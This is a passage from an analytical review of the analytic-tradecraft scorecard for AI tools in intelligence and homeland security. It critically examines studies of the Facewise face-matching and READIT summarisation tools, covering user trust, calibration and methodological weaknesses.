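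The best response is to make the criteria more specific. McMahon proposed how to do this for two of them, distinguishing and alternatives. A generative tool would have to cite its source documents, mark exact quotations and keep facts apart from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those details before it calls the driving evasive, and should cite a source for what counts as evasion. It should also explain why the evidence for each alternative was weaker. An evaluator can check most of these requirements against the documents, but a general instruction to be logical is much harder to check.

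McMahon thought AI tools might well meet such requirements. The US Air Force is still asking how to verify that they do. One of its intelligence units posed the question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an undated call for research.

### Datasheets, model cards and the product label

When the team wrote, AI researchers had proposed several kinds of standard documentation. A datasheet describes the data behind a system. A model card describes a model's intended uses, to discourage people from using it where it is unsuitable. A factsheet covers a whole AI service, including its purpose, performance and security.

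Datasheets and model cards describe a system without grading it, and developers usually write them. The scorecard grades a system's output from the position of an analyst who has to use it. These documents are part of the evidence for a good score on distinguishing, and without them a rater outside the company would struggle to score sourcing at all.

The 2019 paper also sketched a "product label" for language software, modelled on the label on packaged food. It could list percentages for uncertainty, confidence and completeness, along with an F score, which combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. All the figures would come from a standard test scenario. The label would have filled the scorecard's largest gap by showing buyers measured performance next to the ratings. It would also have taken much more work, since someone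 would have to build and maintain a test for each field.

Official policy has so far focused more on documentation than on grading. ODNI's 2025 AI directive called for minimum standards for documenting training data and for a central registry of the agencies' AI models. It also required regular audits and continued testing for unexpected changes in performance, but its policy section has no rating scale.

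## Tests of the scorecard on security officers and analysts

Salehi and colleagues at Arizona State University tested how the scorecard works when airport security officers and intelligence analysts use it, which the 2019 team's own ratings of three tools could not show. They built two AI tools, one for matching faces and one for summarising text, and made two versions of each. They designed the detailed version to score well on the nine criteria and the basic version, which had just enough features for the task, to score badly. Each participant used one version, assigned at random, then filled in the scorecard and two established questionnaires on trust in automation.

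DHS funded the study. Its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, also set up the Center for Accelerating Operational Efficiency (CAOE), the university centre behind some of the later work. Erin Chiou, one of the researchers, wanted to help government and industry acquire AI that people would feel confident using, according to ASU News' *Trust, but verify* (2023).

### Face matching

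The face-matching tool, Facewise, compares the photo on a traveller's ID with one supposedly taken at the checkpoint, and recommends "same" or "different". Officers made their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their minds. The detailed version used the same algorithm as the other version, but added a confidence percentage, a check for expired or altered IDs, and a page on the training photos and how the system reached its result.

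The researchers recruited 152 officers at three airports in Arizona, Nevada and California. They dropped six for very slow responses or very low accuracy, which left 73 for each version. Each officer judged 80 pairs of faces. About half the pairs were hard, and most of the hard ones came from a database of siblings. The algorithm had been right 95% of the time on ordinary test data but was right only about 56% of the time on the hard pairs. An earlier version of the paper, by Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, gave that figure as around 60%. The researchers told officers that the algorithm could make mistakes but not how often it made them.

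Officers rated the detailed version higher on all nine criteria. Its total averaged 26.5, against 21.0 for the basic version, on a scale from 9 to 36. The study scored each criterion from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3. Trust rose on one questionnaire, from 4.18 to 4.62 out of 7, but did not differ significantly on the other. Officers with the detailed version got 77% of the pairs right, against 75% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They also took two seconds longer on each pair.

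A small benefit is still possible. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a slight loss of accuracy to a gain of four or five percentage points, and even two points could matter at a busy airport.

More worryingly, by a rough estimate, trained officers using either version did no better than the algorithm would have done alone. If the algorithm got 95% of the easy pairs right and 56% of the hard ones, it would have scored about 76% overall.

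### Summarising reports

The second tool, READIT, sorts news reports into topics and summarises them, which is much closer to the work the scorecard was meant for. The researchers edited some of its output by hand to make it more useful, so the AI product in the test was partly simulated.

Twenty-three DHS intelligence analysts completed the test remotely. They had about an hour to find a terrorist plot in reports about a fictional city, "Vastopolis", and describe it in 250 words. The researchers included false leads to other plausible threats. The 11 analysts with the detailed version could open the original documents, explore a chart of topic clusters and read about the data and models. The other 12 saw summaries and simpler charts.

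The detailed version again scored higher on the scorecard, with an average total of 27.8 against 19.9. The difference was significant on six criteria, but not on uncertainty, customer relevance or visualization. The two versions scored almost the same on relevance, at 3.18 and 3.17, although the designers had added filters for location and topic to improve it.

The analysts with the detailed version wrote slightly worse reports on average, scoring 2.82 out of 5 against 3.33. This difference was not significant either.

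| Measure | Facewise, detailed | Facewise, basic | READIT, detailed | READIT, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9–36) | 26.5* | 21.0 | 27.8* | 19.9 |
| First trust questionnaire (1–7) | 4.62* | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Second trust questionnaire (1–7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Perceived risk (1–5) | 2.67* | 3.10 | 2.55* | 3.33 |
| Perceived benefit (1–5) | 3.37* | 3.01 | 3.45 | 3.00 |
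| Credibility of results (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 5.39* | 4.44 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

*An asterisk marks a difference between versions that the researchers counted as statistically significant.*

The READIT sample was too small to support strong conclusions, because the researchers could not recruit as many analysts as they wanted in time. The report scores also varied almost as much as a five-point scale allows, so most analysts must have scored near the top or the bottom. With groups this small, the result would have reversed if two or three analysts who missed the plot had found it.

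In the preprint, Salehi and colleagues wrote that four researchers graded each report and averaged their marks. In the journal version, they wrote that two researchers did the grading, agreed about 74% of the time, and used the lower mark when they disagreed. Both versions give identical average scores, so at least one description of the grading is probably wrong.

### Trust is a different thing from deserving trust

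The study's clearest finding is that people who scored a tool highly also tended to trust it. Among the officers, scorecard totals accounted for 31% of the variation on one trust questionnaire and 37% on the other. Among the analysts, the figures were about 60%.

An agency buying software mainly needs to know whether users' trust in it is justified. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when people rely on a system where it is right and resist it where it is wrong. Facewise did little better than a coin toss on the 40 hard pairs, and an officer who followed it on all of them would have made about 18 mistakes. The best user would have trusted it on the easy pairs and largely ignored it on the hard ones, but a questionnaire about the system as a whole can't measure that difference.

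The problem is clearest in the accuracy ratings. Officers rated the detailed version of Facewise significantly higher (2.82) than the basic version (2.42), although both used the same algorithm. The designers had raised the score by displaying a confidence percentage and performance figures based on the training data. Those figures would have been a poor guide to the algorithm's accuracy on the hard pairs.

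The designers also used the same confidence calculation for the uncertainty criterion, and converted it into probabilities of "same" and "different" for analysis of alternatives. Both were reasonable to show an officer, but presenting one number in several ways raised several scores without adding information about whether two faces matched.

The designers also interpreted some of the criteria loosely. The two versions of Facewise differed most on the distinguishing criterion, with averages of 3.19 and 2.15. For that criterion, the designers added a check for expired or altered IDs, which is useful at a checkpoint but does not separate source material from the system's own conclusions.

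Salehi and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that the link between the scorecard and "appropriate trust or trustworthiness remains an open question", a caution missing from the preprint's abstract. They also said they had not checked whether trust matched performance, although they thought this could be done for Facewise. It would be harder for READIT, which gives no direct answers that can be marked right or wrong.

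On performance, the researchers replied that good analysis does not guarantee good decisions either, since workload, task difficulty and the working environment all matter. They also suggested that weaknesses in the tools might have hidden a benefit. In pilot tests of READIT, for instance, people thought the size of a topic's bubble showed its importance, when it actually showed frequency. The training video explained this, but the researchers did not check that the analysts had understood.

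These explanations are plausible. The comparison with human analysis is a fair defence of the scorecard as a standard for presenting information, but a weaker defence of using it to approve a system. In the preprint, the researchers had reasoned that the criteria would make AI more transparent and trustworthy, that people would therefore use it more, and that people and AI would then perform better together. The study supports part of the first half of this chain, but found no evidence that people and AI performed better together.

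### How independent the ratings were

The same people rated the tool on the scorecard and rated their trust in it, in one sitting, just after using it. Someone who liked the tool, or who rates generously, would give higher ratings on both. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect the raters rather than the tool.

The figures for Facewise suggest that this happened. Each extra point on the scorecard was associated with an extra 0.12 points on the second trust questionnaire. The two versions were 5.5 points apart on the scorecard. If the features alone explained the link, trust should have differed by about 0.66 points, but it differed by only 0.26.

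The nine ratings were also strongly correlated. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for both tools. Such a high value is desirable in a questionnaire about a single attitude, but less so in a scorecard whose main appeal is finding a specific weakness, because it suggests that many people based all nine ratings on an overall impression.

The scoring form also gave participants a lot of help by describing, next to each criterion, the relevant feature of the version they had used. For example, when officers with the basic version rated how well it helped them understand its results, the form told them that it gave no information on how it reached its recommendation, so low ratings were to be expected. Even with this help, officers who had used the same version typically differed by most of a grade on any one criterion. Agency staff would probably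 disagree more if they had to find the features themselves.

Critics might also object that the researchers used the scorecard both to design the tools and to judge them. Salehi and colleagues replied that the participants had not helped design the tools or the scorecard, so they had no reason to favour either. The researchers also described the study as a first check that the scorecard can distinguish products built to different standards. Their reply is fair on the participants' motives, but it doesn't address the hints on the form.

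Two of the scorecard's creators, James Sung of DHS and Erik Blasch of the Air Force's research office, co-wrote the study. They helped to conceive and design it, interpret the results and recruit participants. DHS also paid for the work and employed the people tested. The team still published disappointing results on performance, which counts in its favour. But a replication by people with no stake in the scorecard would be more useful than another study by the same group.

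The researchers compared the versions on 22 measures per tool and described no correction for running so many tests, so a single significant result could be due to chance. For READIT, only one trust measure differed significantly, the part of the second questionnaire about the tool's purpose. The journal version states that one extra scorecard point lowers an analyst's perceived risk by 4.9, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The other published figures imply a drop of about 0.1.

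### A design method based on the scorecard

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method based on the researchers' experience of building READIT. The design team first talks to future users about their needs, then follows nine steps. It decides what the system should do and sets a target score for each criterion. Next it sketches features, combines them into mock-ups and asks outsiders to score these. If the scores are good enough, the team builds a working prototype and tests it with users before deciding whether to finish the product.

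The first version of READIT was supposed to summarise social media posts, and the test scenario was public feeling about a new US consulate building in London. The team recruited 43 people online, who watched a recorded walk-through and rated the tool without using it. Those who saw the detailed design gave it significantly higher scores on eight of the nine criteria and trusted it more.

The team then dropped the design because pilot participants and the project's advisers doubted that it could become a credible working tool, and the researchers had no suitable data to run it on. They switched to the news reports and started again. The method had helped the team catch the problem early, but the scorecard had not, because it showed the abandoned design meeting its goals.

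Cohen and colleagues were generous in concluding that the second version of READIT had met its objectives. They had aimed for "excellent", the top mark, on every criterion of the detailed version, but no criterion averaged more than 3.27 out of 4 among the analysts, which is closer to "good".

The team also tried to work out which features had encouraged trust. A tab describing the system and its technology was most strongly linked to trust, mainly trust in the tool's purpose. However, the analysts had not rated individual features, so the team estimated each feature's score from the criteria it was supposed to serve. The result therefore can't show what would happen if a designer removed the tab.

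Under the method, teams testing a mock-up must collect scorecard ratings, but teams testing a prototype are only "highly encouraged" to measure how much it improves users' decisions. Given the results for Facewise and READIT, it would make sense to require both.

### Later research and use by agencies

Cohen, Mancenido, Grimm and Chiou returned to face matching in a 2024 conference paper on trust calibration, which the main study had left open. Their model used several measures of behaviour. They reported in a one-sentence summary that aspects of how people interact with the AI help explain when and how features inspired by the scorecard improve decisions. The features may therefore help some officers or help in some situations, even though the average gain was too small to detect. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much they help.

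The centre has continued to study face matching. CAOE's *CHIMERAS* describes a project on teamwork between people and AI that uses face matching and baggage inspection as test cases.

Another project, MEGAWATT, led by Chiou and Michelle Mancenido, applies the scorecard to ChatGPT. According to CAOE's *Enhancing AI for Homeland Security*, it assesses how well ChatGPT meets the nine criteria and whether a few worked examples help it do so. It also examines whether conversation increases users' trust and engagement, which the criteria do not explicitly cover. Asking follow-up questions could help an analyst find a mistake, or could make a wrong answer more reassuring, so the project will need to measure accuracy as well as trust. It is unclear whether the project has published any results.

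Researchers have also applied the scorecard to air traffic control, satellite imaging and responses to cyberattacks. Cohen and colleagues cite this work, along with the Facewise study, as evidence that the scorecard is effective outside intelligence analysis. Blasch is an author of all four papers they cite, so the papers are weak evidence of wide adoption.

There is no clear public evidence that an agency has used the scorecard to choose or approve a system. Facewise and READIT were research platforms, and the team decided against developing READIT further. An agency could still have used the scorecard internally when buying software, since it is a short checklist and buyers don't have to publish the results.
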